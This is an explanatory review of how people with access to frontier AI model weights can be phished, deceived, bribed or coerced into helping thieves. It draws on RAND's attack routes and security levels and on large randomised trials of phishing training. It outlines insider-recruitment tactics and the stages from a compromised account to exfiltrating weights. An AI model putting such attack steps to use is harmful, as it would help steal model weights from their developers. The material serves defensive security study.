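# Human-factor vulnerabilities in protecting frontier model weights from theft

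## Model weights, the people who can reach them, and how they are targeted

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, uses them in a long series of calculations that turn a prompt into an answer. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who can read the files can copy them, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

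Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their frontier models secret and sell access to their outputs. Employees and contractors hold the accounts, keys and door passes that lead to the weights, so an outsider who wants them can try to trick, persuade, pay or threaten one of these people. There is very little direct evidence on how often such an attempt would work on an AI company's staff, or whether training makes it less likely to work.

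### Why a copy is worth stealing

The main public analysis of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. RAND concentrated on weights because they combine everything expensive about a model (computing power, data and research) in one object. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief still needs suitable hardware, some expertise and knowledge of the model's architecture, though it may be possible to work out the architecture from the weights.

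Most of a developer's safeguards stop working once someone else has the weights file. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, pointed out that a thief can run the model where the company can't monitor it and train away the refusals the company built in. Rodriguez objected that a stolen model soon falls behind the next generation. Nevo accepted that this matters for competition between countries, but added that a theft might still save the thief years. It matters much less for misuse, because a model that can help someone do serious harm can still do so after its maker has released a better one.

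### Where the weights are and who can reach them

RAND distinguishes five settings in which a company has to protect weights: training, research on the trained model, internal use, the public service that answers customers' queries, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Customers of the public service use the weights only through an interface that returns answers. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI says it offers outsiders its most capable models this way to keep control over the weights. Staff often need more access than this. The files mostly sit in data centres, but in the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on AI security, reported that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Thiergart expected this practice to fade.

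Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously. These people included the developers who train models, the engineers who run the infrastructure, and interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model. The figure comes from one well-informed outsider in August 2024, and companies may have cut the number since. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over whether the number had to fall to the low tens.

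Many more people can reach the weights indirectly. A help-desk worker who can reset a researcher's password or register a new sign-in device is nearly as useful to a thief as the researcher. An executive's assistant often reads the executive's mail and can send requests that colleagues will act on with little thought. RAND was especially concerned about "break glass" access, the emergency or compliance privileges that may give access to every relevant encryption key. The people who hold it may work in operations, legal or law enforcement, and RAND judged some of these departments less technically adept and easier to attack.

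Others are not employees. Cloud and data-centre workers handle the machines. A cleaner or maintenance contractor needs only entry to the right room. Outside auditors and evaluators, who check systems or test models, may have privileged accounts on internal networks. Data vendors, whose workers write and grade training examples, seldom need the weights, but attackers can still get in through a vendor's account. The thieves who took tens of millions of background-check records from the US Office of Personnel Management got in this way, using a login they had stolen from a subcontractor.

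### Deceived, willing and coerced helpers

Social engineering means getting access or information by deceiving people instead of breaking software. Phishing is a form of social engineering that uses a deceptive message to make the recipient click a link, run a file or give up credentials such as a password or login code. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person or a small group. Pretexting, another form of social engineering, relies on a false identity or story and can happen by message, by phone or in person. For example, a caller might pose as a colleague locked out of an account. Phishing and pretexting overlap, since a spear-phishing message usually includes such a story.

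In insider recruitment, an outsider persuades, pays or pressures an insider (any employee or contractor with authorised access) to misuse that access. Unlike a phished employee, who believes that the login page is real and the request is routine, a recruited insider knows that the act breaks a rule, even if the recruiter has lied about nearly everything else.

Recruiters lie, which makes recruitment easier than many employers assume. RAND describes how a recruiter can hide the true sponsor and tailor the story to the target's convictions. The recruiter tells an employee who wants more openness that the material will serve transparency, and tells one who fears fast AI progress that it will slow the race. A friendly approach can also turn into coercion. In Nevo's account, the recruiter first asks for small favours that seem harmless, then threatens to report those favours when the target resists.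 Some governments also threaten relatives.

The distinction between employees who are deceived and those who knowingly take part matters for choosing defences. Training to spot fake messages may help an employee who would otherwise be fooled, but it has no obvious effect on one who has agreed to take money. Phishing-resistant sign-in uses a cryptographic key tied to the genuine site, so a fake site gains nothing reusable. This stops a common form of credential theft, but not an insider who logs in properly and then misuses the session. Neither risk is negligible. RAND observes that much of insider risk comes from the mistakes and careless habits of people with no bad intent.

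### From one person to a stolen file

A theft that begins with a person usually has several stages, and the attacker can fail at each of them.

A phisher may start by sending thousands of messages or by writing one for a single engineer. Someone recruiting an insider first looks for a person with access and some weakness or grievance, then often approaches them under a false identity through a professional relationship, at a conference or online.

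If the contact works, the attacker gains either a helper or a foothold, such as a working password, a live login session or a program running on an employee's computer. Ordinary multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, does not always prevent a foothold. RAND cites a criminal service that could get around it and rented for $400 a month.

The first account or device an attacker compromises will rarely give access to the weights, so the attacker has to gain further access. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, attackers exploited outdated software on an employee's personal computer, recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. At an AI company, an attacker might similarly move from a recruiter's mailbox to an engineer's account, and from there to the systems that store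 or run the model. An insider who already has full read access to the weights can skip this stage, which is the main reason a recruited researcher is more useful to an attacker than a phished employee in another department.

The thief then has to copy the weights. If the company encrypts the stored files, the thief also needs the keys, or has to copy the weights while a machine has them decrypted for use.

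The last stage is exfiltration, copying the data out of the organisation's systems without permission. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and their size helps the defender. Over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer. Nevo suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that some internal interfaces might release only 100 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 2,500 years. At speeds between these, the outcome depends largely on whether anyone notices an unusual transfer.

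The failure rate in a phishing test is the share of recipients who take the unsafe action, so it measures only an early part of this chain. A company where 10 per cent of staff click on a test message does not face a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights. But an attacker can try many people and needs only one to respond, so in a large workforce a low failure rate is less reassuring than it looks.

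### RAND's attack routes, attackers and security levels

RAND lists 38 routes to the weights, which it calls "attack vectors", in nine categories. Most are technical, from unpatched software to eavesdropping on a machine's electrical emissions. One route, social engineering, covers phishing and pretexting. The category "human intelligence" contains five more: bribes and cooperation, extortion, planting a candidate in a job, gaining leverage over the organisation (through an investment, for instance), and access that the organisation's leaders approve. Several routes in other categories also depend on someone making a mistake. Exposed credentials are often passwords that someone wrote down or left in public code, and a booby-trapped USB stick works only if an employee plugs it in.

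The report sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Experts then rated how feasible each route was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores for four kinds of route that work through people, as RAND gives them, are these:

| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Social engineering | Exposed credentials | Bribes; extortion | Planted candidate |
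|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with few resources but real access | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| OC4: leading state-backed groups, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
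| OC5: the most capable states, top priority | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In RAND's table, social engineering scores at least as high as any other route for the two weakest classes of attacker. Bribery and extortion become feasible only for an attacker who has the resources of a crime syndicate or is already inside.

These scores are rounded central values of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. Their opinions on the human intelligence routes varied widely, although they generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. A "success" means a real step towards the weights, which may fall far short of theft. The assumed victim is an average technology company with only basic protection, which includes multifactor authentication and some security training for new staff but not the hardware keys that make sign-in phishing-resistant.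 The top score for social engineering is therefore not an estimate of how a well-defended AI company would fare.

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the attacker classes, so a system at SL3 should probably stop an OC3 operation. SL1 requires the basic training just mentioned. SL2 adds periodic mandatory training for everyone and hardware keys for sensitive actions, and confines the weights to servers. Its threat model excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 does cover insiders, and adds an insider-threat programme, security tests that simulate a disloyal employee and a requirement that more than one person authorise sensitive actions. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests of employees. SL5 requires that the weights, except those in production use, be kept on a completely isolated network and that someone supervise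 every visitor to them. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach.

Companies do not publish their security level. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, with some much lower. A 2026 newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them broadly at SL3. Both are unaudited outside judgements. If they are right, the typical company has defences meant to stop criminals and disgruntled employees, while RAND thinks the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

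### What others have added since 2024

Much of the later work concerns the top of the scale. The task force that Thiergart co-leads has more than 50 participants, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, and its plans cover insiders as well as computer, physical and supply-chain security. Task force members Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first set of detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It contains 43 controls and starts with facilities, hardware and workforce, because those take years to prepare. None of this work measures how staff behave under attack.

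RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), deals more directly with human factors, but it covers the techniques and know-how behind AI progress rather than weights. A stolen weight file is a working model, whereas a stolen insight helps a rival build better ones. The 20 experts consulted ranked human intelligence gathering as the most pressing threat and thought social engineering feasible even for the weakest attackers. That ranking can't be assumed to apply to weights, because an insight, unlike a multi-terabyte file, can leak in a short conversation.

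The report's arguments that AI researchers are vulnerable partly carry over. Research culture rewards openness, so a stranger's technical question seems normal. Conferences make researchers easy to approach, the complexity of their work provides plausible excuses for asking questions, and remote workers have fewer chances to check a request with a colleague in passing. These are expert judgements, and the report includes no test of researchers.

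The follow-up lists 44 routes and describes 38 of them as inherited from 2024, but the two lists do not match that closely. For example, the new one includes seduction as a separate route and omits password guessing. Comparing the totals is therefore of little use in judging whether the danger has grown.

### What evidence there is

No AI company appears to have published a phishing trial or a social engineering audit of its own staff. Almost all public data comes from other workplaces, so estimates of AI companies' vulnerability based on it could be too high or too low. AI engineers probably know more about computers than the average employee, and their companies can afford good sign-in systems. But these engineers also attract more skilled and more patient attackers than most employees do.

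Randomised trials give the strongest evidence about training. An employer randomly assigns some staff to training and then sends everyone simulated phishing messages, so training probably caused any difference in failure rates between the groups. Each trial covers only one workforce and the lures (the stories the messages tell) that its designers chose. Records that follow employees for years show who clicks repeatedly and who alerts the security team, but without random assignment they cannot separate the effect of training from everything else that changed over that time. Experiments with personalised or AI-written messages measure how much a more capable attacker gains over one who sends a mass mailing.

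Email tests don't cover attackers who phone staff or turn up at reception. Social engineering audits, in which authorised testers try to deceive an organisation's staff, cover both, but the organisations that commission an audit and let the results be published may not be typical.

Criminal and espionage cases prove that a method has worked against real defences, and court papers can describe in detail how. These cases give no success rate, because nobody counts the approaches that targets ignored or never reported. They also over-represent attackers who got caught. RAND warns that an estimate based only on detected operations would understate what advanced attackers do. Its examples of bribed or ideologically motivated insiders come from American intelligence, the FBI and the Navy. Disclosures by AI companies are the only evidence about the people who work at those companies, and they cover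 only incidents that a company noticed and either chose or had to make public.

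## Randomised trials of phishing training at work

### Why a trial needs a control group

Many companies judge their phishing training by comparing failure rates before and after it, which is unreliable because the failure rate depends heavily on the lure, and the lure changes from one test to the next. At UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended email account, while 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. If the centre had sent the vacation message before training and the account message after it, its failure rate would have fallen by more than 90% even if the training had taught staff nothing.

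Sticking to one theme doesn't solve the problem. San Diego's message about open enrolment, when staff choose their benefits for the year, fooled only 7.6% of recipients, although the vacation message also concerned benefits. Published averages don't help much either. In *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, Sommestad and Karlzén pooled field experiments from 48 papers and found a mean failure rate of 21%. A company with a 10% failure rate on its own test still can't tell whether its staff are unusually careful or its lure was unusually weak.

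Trials can isolate the effect of training by comparing trained staff with an untrained control group chosen at random. The lures, the season and the news affect both groups equally, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance comes from the training.

### The UC San Diego Health trial

Between January and October 2023, UC San Diego Health sent its full-time staff one simulated phishing message in each of eight months. Ho, Mirian and colleagues reported the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Their data covers 19,789 employees, including doctors, nurses, accountants, administrators and IT staff. An employee failed a test by clicking the link in the message.

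The centre randomly divided these people into five groups of about 3,950 and kept them in the same groups for the whole trial. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error page. In the other four, anyone who clicked saw a lesson straight away, which the industry calls embedded training. One group got a static page of general advice, and another got the same page adapted to the message they had just clicked on, with its warning signs highlighted. The remaining two groups got a question-and-answer exercise, one in a general version and the other in an adapted one. Within each group, staff received the lures in one of four orders, so that the researchers could separate the effect of a lure from the effect of the month.

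In the first month, 9.7% of staff failed a phishing test. By the eighth, 56% had failed at least once, 25.9% at least twice and 3.5% at least four times. One person failed every test. Hundreds of employees passed seven tests and then failed the last one, so passing a test is weak evidence that someone will resist the next phishing message.

### Annual awareness training

UC San Diego Health also requires every employee to take a security course once a year. KnowBe4, a company that sells such courses, supplied the videos and quizzes, which are mostly about social engineering. Because there was no untrained group, Ho and colleagues compared staff who had finished the course recently with staff who had finished it long ago. Hiring dates vary, so in any month some employees had just finished it, while about 16% were overdue to repeat it.

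Recently trained staff did not fail less often than staff who had taken the course longer ago, as would be expected if the course helped and the benefit wore off. The odds ratio for failure was 0.998 for each additional 30 days since the course, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.996 to 1.000. The odds of failing are the probability of failing divided by the probability of not failing, and an odds ratio compares two such odds, with 1 meaning no difference. Taken at face value, the estimate means failure became slightly less likely with more time since the course, the opposite of what a fading benefit would produce.

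This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because employees who let their training lapse may differ from the rest. Comparing people trained recently with people trained long ago would also miss any benefit that lasted for years after a first course, because both groups would share it. Such a lasting benefit would fit poorly with earlier research, in which what people learned usually faded within months.

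### The effect of embedded training

The evidence on embedded training is stronger, because assignment was random. Ho and colleagues give these failure rates for each lure:

| Lure | Control group | Four trained groups, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended email account | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Open enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.4% to 7.5% |
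| Document on OneDrive | 9.9% | 8.5% to 9.4% |
| Document on Docusign | 11.1% | 9.8% to 10.2% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

The trained groups usually did better than the control group, though the results were almost the same on the vacation message. No type of lesson was consistently best. Averaged over the ten lures, the control group failed 13.76% of the time and the trained groups 12.04%, a gap of 1.7 percentage points.

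Ho and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for the lure, the month, the order of the messages and each person's earlier failures. It gave an odds ratio of 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), which they describe as a 9.5% lower likelihood of failing. This relative reduction is consistent with the small absolute one. A failure rate of 13.76% corresponds to odds of about 0.16. Multiplying those odds by 0.905 gives 0.144, or a failure rate of 12.6%, a little over one point lower. The raw gap is slightly larger because it counts every lure equally and makes none of the model's adjustments. On either calculation, training prevented one or two clicks for every hundred messages. The effect is almost certainly real, but it is tiny compared with the difference between one lure and another.

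### Why so little changed

Part of the explanation is that embedded training gives a lesson only to people who click, who were about 10% of staff in a typical San Diego test. Over the eight months, 9,049 employees in the trained groups, somewhat more than half, saw at least one lesson, and some saw their first only at the end. The trial therefore measured the effect of running a training programme, which is what an employer needs to know. The effect of reading a lesson carefully could be larger.

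Few people read the lessons carefully. Depending on the type of lesson, between 37% and 51% of sessions had no recorded time on the page, although some of those zeros may come from browsers that blocked the timing script. More than three-quarters of sessions lasted under a minute. Staff completed 24% of all sessions, ranging from 15.6% for the general exercise to 32.6% for the general advice page.

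Employees completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones, so boredom with repeated training doesn't seem to be the reason. Ho and colleagues think it more likely that people treat security as a distraction from their work.

Among employees who received the interactive exercises, those who had completed at least one were less likely to fail later tests than those who had completed none (odds ratio 0.809, 95% confidence interval 0.730 to 0.896). Employees who completed a static lesson were no less likely to fail than those who completed none. Among employees who completed several static lessons, the odds of failing rose by 18.5% with each extra lesson (odds ratio 1.185).

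People were not randomly assigned to finish a lesson, so these results don't establish that exercises work and advice pages do harm. Those who chose to finish may already have been more conscientious, which would make the training look more effective than it was. A second bias would make it look less effective. Only people who keep failing get the chance to complete several lessons, so frequent completers will tend to be easy to fool. Ho and colleagues adjusted for earlier failures, but this may not remove the second bias completely.

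They argue that selection can't fully explain the result, because conscientious people should have finished the static lessons too, yet those who did gained nothing. The argument has some force, but an employee could finish the advice page by scrolling to a button at the bottom, while the exercise required an answer to every question. Finishing the exercise may therefore have been a better test of conscientiousness. A trial could settle the question by requiring a random half of staff to complete the exercise, which the San Diego trial did not do.

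The trial is also limited to one healthcare organisation, and it counted a click as a failure without measuring whether the person would have entered a password. The error page may have made some of the control group suspicious, in which case the true effect of training is a little larger than measured.

### A trial in which trained staff did worse

An earlier trial of similar size, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), had a more discouraging result. It took place at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. The company sent eight simulated phishing messages to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees over 15 months, from July 2019 to October 2020. Only half of the participants saw a training page after a dangerous action, such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document).

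The half with training clicked 3,593 times and the half without it 3,087 times. Each half received about 59,000 messages, so the click rates were roughly 6.1% and 5.2%. The trained half also took more dangerous actions, 2,730 against 2,155, which is a wider gap than for clicks. One would expect training to have an effect on people who had already failed once, but 801 people in the trained half clicked on two or more messages, compared with 647 in the other half.

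Lain and colleagues suspected that the training page gave employees a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have mistaken the page for a security system that had just stopped a real attack. This explanation is plausible but only a guess, since just 151 of the 1,000 employees approached completed the questionnaire. The training was also voluntary, and nobody recorded how many people read it.

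One large trial found a small benefit from embedded training and another found a small harm, each of about one or two percentage points. The trials differed in their lessons, their workforces and the time between messages, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

The same company also tried warning banners on suspicious messages, and these had a much bigger effect. Employees who saw no banner clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 for those who saw a detailed one. This reduction of about two-thirds may be smaller in everyday use. The company put the banners only on its simulated messages, so some employees may have learned that a banner meant a test. On a live system, banners would also appear on harmless mail, and people might start to ignore them.

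Lain and colleagues also found that staff can detect a phishing campaign quickly once they have an easy way to report it. The company added a reporting button to its email program. About 10% of the reports of simulated messages arrived within five minutes of delivery and 30% to 40% within half an hour, and employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months. The researchers estimated that if a campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. During the last five months, employees' reports exposed 252 real campaigns with a total of 28,830 emails.

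Once one employee reports a phishing email, the company can delete the remaining copies, which protects people who would have clicked. Reporting works best against mass mailings. If an attacker writes to a single engineer, there may be no other recipient to report the message.

### Reminders and lesson content

It is puzzling that embedded training ever helps if staff barely read the lessons. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested whether the benefit comes from the reminder that phishing exists. Their partner, a Swiss company with around 60,000 employees, sent three simulated phishing messages to 4,554 staff over six weeks in 2021. In this trial, an employee failed by entering login details on the fake site. Some of those who failed saw the usual training page. Others got no lesson, only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that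 a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group received nothing.

Among employees who failed at least once, the results were as follows:

| Response to a failure | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning email and the training page both worked significantly better than no response, and did not differ significantly from each other. On the looser measure of clicking the link, the warning email outperformed the training page, even though it taught nothing about phishing.

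These percentages reflect small counts, with ten people in the control group (7.9%) and one in the training group (0.7%). The trial also did not test a reminder alone, because the warning email included a threat and the manager's name. Fear of embarrassment may have contributed to the result.

Interviews with 25 of the participants support the reminder explanation. Most of those who had failed at least two tests had closed the training page without reading it, often because they were busy or realised at once that they had failed a test. Those who had read it said they already knew the advice. They blamed their mistakes on the volume of email and the pressure to get through it. As the earlier questionnaire results had suggested, a few had misunderstood the exercise and thought the page was part of a system protecting them from a real attack. The 25 volunteered from about 200 people approached,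 so their views may not be typical.

If the messages work as reminders, that may also explain why the 15-month trial found no benefit. Its eight messages were much further apart than the three in this trial, and alertness may fade within weeks. The San Diego trial's monthly schedule and its result both fall between those of the other two, but three trials are too few to establish a pattern.

Lain and colleagues also tested several possible improvements in the 2021 trial. Sending the lesson the next day worked about as well as showing it immediately. A box of chocolates for reporting a phishing message did not lead to more reports. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice brought no measurable improvement either, but that comparison involved only a few dozen people, each with at most one test left to fail, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

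### Earlier and later trials

The finding that people don't read the lesson is more than ten years old. *Going Spear Phishing* (2014), by Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues, described a workplace experiment with three rounds of simulated spear phishing. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, the trained and untrained groups did not differ significantly in their failure rates. Many participants clicked on every link or on none, whatever they had been shown.

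According to Vanderbilt University, where one of the researchers was a dean, some participants told the help desk they feared that the training page was itself part of the attack. That was a sensible reason to leave the page, since they had just learned that the link that opened it was dangerous.

MITRE (2011), the research organisation where two of the researchers worked, listed the experiment's main limits in slides on its design. The staff came from one company, the experiment could not record whether anyone read the page, and the participants were more highly educated than most workers. The participants' education makes the result more relevant to AI companies, since it suggests that education alone doesn't make embedded training effective.

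Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested courses that staff take before receiving any simulated phishing message. The trial covered 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm between December 2024 and April 2025. About 6,000 watched lectures and took a quiz. About 6,000 others did the same and then practised on sample phishing messages. A control group of 462 received no training until the study ended. Within three months of the training, everyone received one simulated phishing message.

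The trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and the control group 9.8%. The trained employees reported 9.7% of messages and the control group 8.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the practice exercises made no clear difference. This trial had an untrained group for comparison, which San Diego's study of annual training lacked.

But the control group was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The firm had to train most of its staff for legal reasons, which left only 462 people untrained, so the uncertainty on the difference in click rates is nearly three percentage points in each direction. The trial could have missed a reduction of about two points, which is more than training achieved in San Diego, so the title claims more than the data support. The result does rule out the large reductions that training companies advertise, at least for this firm and this course.

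Rozema and Davis also rated their lures with the Phish Scale, a method from NIST, the American standards agency. It scores a message by how many visible warning signs it contains and how well its story fits the recipient's work. Click rates were 7.0% for easy lures, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. A company can therefore lower its failure rate by sending easier messages.

The one hint in favour of training was that its effect was 9 to 10 percentage points more favourable on hard lures than on easy ones. Trained staff seem to have clicked more than the control group on easy lures, so any drop in clicks on hard lures was probably smaller than this. The estimate for hard lures also depends on fewer than 170 untrained people, if the control group received the same mix of messages as everyone else. The result would matter if another trial confirmed it, because anyone trying to steal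 frontier model weights is likely to send hard lures.

Staff reports again offered some protection. For about half of the 17 lures that drew both clicks and reports, the first report came before the first click. Training did not significantly change how often this happened.

### The case for training

Most of the favourable evidence comes from studies in which volunteers take a lesson and then a quiz, or sort genuine emails from fake ones. Training usually works in these studies, but the volunteers know they are taking part in a study about security, and they pay attention. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, participants spent 15 minutes on the training. At San Diego, most people had work to do and spent a few seconds on the training. Even the gains in knowledge tend to disappear, after four or five months in some studies and after one month in another.

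*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies of security training of all kinds, not only training against phishing. It measured effects in standard deviations so that different studies could be compared. Training improved attitudes and knowledge by 1.02, a large effect. The estimate for behaviour was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. That interval includes both no effect and a large one, so it is too wide to support the paper's conclusion that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour. The difference between the two estimates does show that good quiz results are poor evidence of safer behaviour.

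Some field experiments with control groups have also had better results. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a study of repeat clicking, reviews a 2017 experiment by Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher with 355 students, lecturers and staff at a university. Some participants learned rules for spotting phishing. Others had mindfulness training, which taught them to pause and think about what they were being asked to do. Afterwards, the mindfulness group was less susceptible to phishing than both the rules group and an untrained control group. The idea fits what the Swiss employees said about inattention, and an easy lure can't explain the result because there was a control group. But 355 people is a small sample for an experiment with several versions of the training, and nobody appears to have repeated it at the scale of the big workplace trials.

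Supporters of training also object that the large trials tested optional lessons. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, studied a European holding company that made lessons compulsory. Its 20 subsidiaries sent more than 13,000 simulated messages to about 1,300 employees during 2024. Anyone who failed had to complete a short course before returning to work. Tóth and colleagues report that the failure rate halved within six months.

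There was no untrained group, so the improvement could only be measured against the first month's results. The San Diego lures showed why that comparison is unreliable, and the lures here varied even more. The company used 31, with failure rates from zero to 36%, and different groups of employees received different ones. Most staff were also away in July and August, when fewer people were reading email. Compulsory lessons may well have helped, but the study doesn't show how much of the fall in failures they caused. The only randomised test of compulsory lessons is the small Swiss comparison. In an American healthcare study that Ho and colleagues review, employees who had failed at least five tests took an intensive compulsory course and still failed more often than their colleagues afterwards. They might have done even worse without the course, so this doesn't prove it was useless.

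The largest reported improvements come from companies that sell training. KnowBe4 (2026) analysed 42 million simulated messages sent to 14.8 million people and reported that the share of employees likely to fall for phishing drops from 33.2% before training to 20.1% after 90 days and 4.2% after a year. The company calls this a 79% reduction, but a fall from 33.2% to 4.2% is an 87% reduction.

The dataset is large but has no control group, and several things besides learning could lower the numbers. Customers may send easier messages over time. Employees may learn to recognise the style of a test without getting better at spotting real attacks. Organisations that keep up a programme for a year may have been more careful from the start. None of this proves that the training has no effect. But KnowBe4 also supplied San Diego's annual course, and an analysis that accounted for lure and month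 found that recent trainees there did no better than anyone else.

Industry responses to the trials have varied. *Data Confirms Value of Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing*, written by Grimes and Kraemer for KnowBe4, emphasises how often training happens and how long it continues. More frequent messages would help if training works mainly by reminding people, but the company's customer data can't separate that effect from the effect of a change in phishing lures.

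Proofpoint, which supplied San Diego's embedded training, concedes more in its response, acknowledging that the large randomised trials in real workplaces detected almost no benefit from yearly courses or simulated phishing. This is a significant admission from a company that sells the product. Proofpoint accepts that laboratory results often fail to carry over to workplaces, but considers this only part of the explanation. The argument has since moved on to how programmes should change, though *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) still called the value of simulation training hotly debated.

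### How much protection to expect

There is no good evidence that annual awareness courses make staff less likely to click. The San Diego and fintech studies have different weaknesses but reached the same result. Embedded training can help a little, but it has also backfired, and the best estimate is that in ordinary use it prevents one or two clicks per hundred messages. A company that dropped these programmes to pay for something else would probably not see more successful phishing. Regulators and insurers may still require them, and a course may have other uses, such as showing new employees where the reporting button is.

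Suppose an attacker emails ten employees, and each decides independently whether to click. At the average click rates in the San Diego study, the chance of at least one click is 77% if the staff are untrained and 72% if the company runs embedded training. For untrained staff, the chance is 98% with the vacation lure and 15% with the suspended-account lure. An attacker can therefore raise the chance of a click far more by choosing a better lure than a company can lower it by training its staff.

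A compulsory interactive exercise might work better than the pages most people closed, and training may help more against difficult messages than against easy ones. Either possibility could change this assessment, and both should be tested in a large trial. Frequent reminders look more promising than either, though they too have been tested only briefly. In the meantime, Ho and colleagues recommend spending on technical measures, such as hardware keys for signing in and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site. These measures still work when an employee is tired or in a hurry.

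It is harder to know how far the results apply to AI companies. Lain and colleagues could not say whether their findings would hold at software companies with highly specialised staff. If engineers click on phishing links less often than nurses or shop workers, training has even less to improve. The large trials mostly imitated mass mailings, not messages written for one person, and none tested whether training helps against deception by phone or in person.

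## Multi-year records of which employees click and report

The trials measured whether training changes a workforce's average failure rate. A company guarding model weights also needs to know how failures are spread across its staff. It can keep people away from sensitive systems if a few identifiable employees do most of the clicking, but it has to protect everyone with access if almost anyone will click when the wrong message arrives on a busy day. The best evidence comes from records that follow the same people through many simulated attacks, which show that some people are persistently easier to fool but that most clicks come from people who rarely click.

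### How concentrated the clicking is

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed logs from 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large research university ran between June 2016 and February 2020. The logs cover 192,840 messages sent to 19,341 faculty and staff, with a median of 11 messages per person. Recipients clicked on 12.47% of the messages and reported 5.62%.

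People who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20.04% of the time, about twice the 9.25% rate for everyone else. But non-clickers were so much more numerous that they produced roughly three-quarters of the next round's clicks.

A shorter record has a similar pattern. *Avoiding the Hook* (Sutter, Bozkir and colleagues, 2022) reports on 31,940 university users, including students, who were each sent up to twelve simulated messages. The table compares the results with those expected by chance if everyone had received nine messages (the average) and had the same 11% probability of clicking on each.

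| Messages clicked | Share of users | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
| One | 27% | 39% |
| Two | 16% | 19% |
| Three | 7% | 6% |
| Four or more | 4% | 1% |

More people are at both extremes than chance would produce, so users differ, although some of the gap arises because they did not all receive the same number of messages. People who clicked only once or twice made about 59% of all clicks. Those who clicked four or more times made about 19%, so about four-fifths of the clicks would have remained even if the university had stopped everyone in that group.

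This is compatible with a claim that security staff often hear, that a minority of users makes most of the clicks. The podcast Cyber Ways reports that finding from a 2021 paper by Posey and Canham. Among Sutter's users, too, the 27% who clicked at least twice made 73% of the clicks. But a quarter of the workforce is too many people to treat as a short list of problem employees.

### Lasting differences and the effect of the last click

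People who clicked last time are more likely to click again. This may be because some employees' work, habits or knowledge of computers make them easier to fool year after year. Alternatively, the click and the lesson page that followed it may have changed what they did next.

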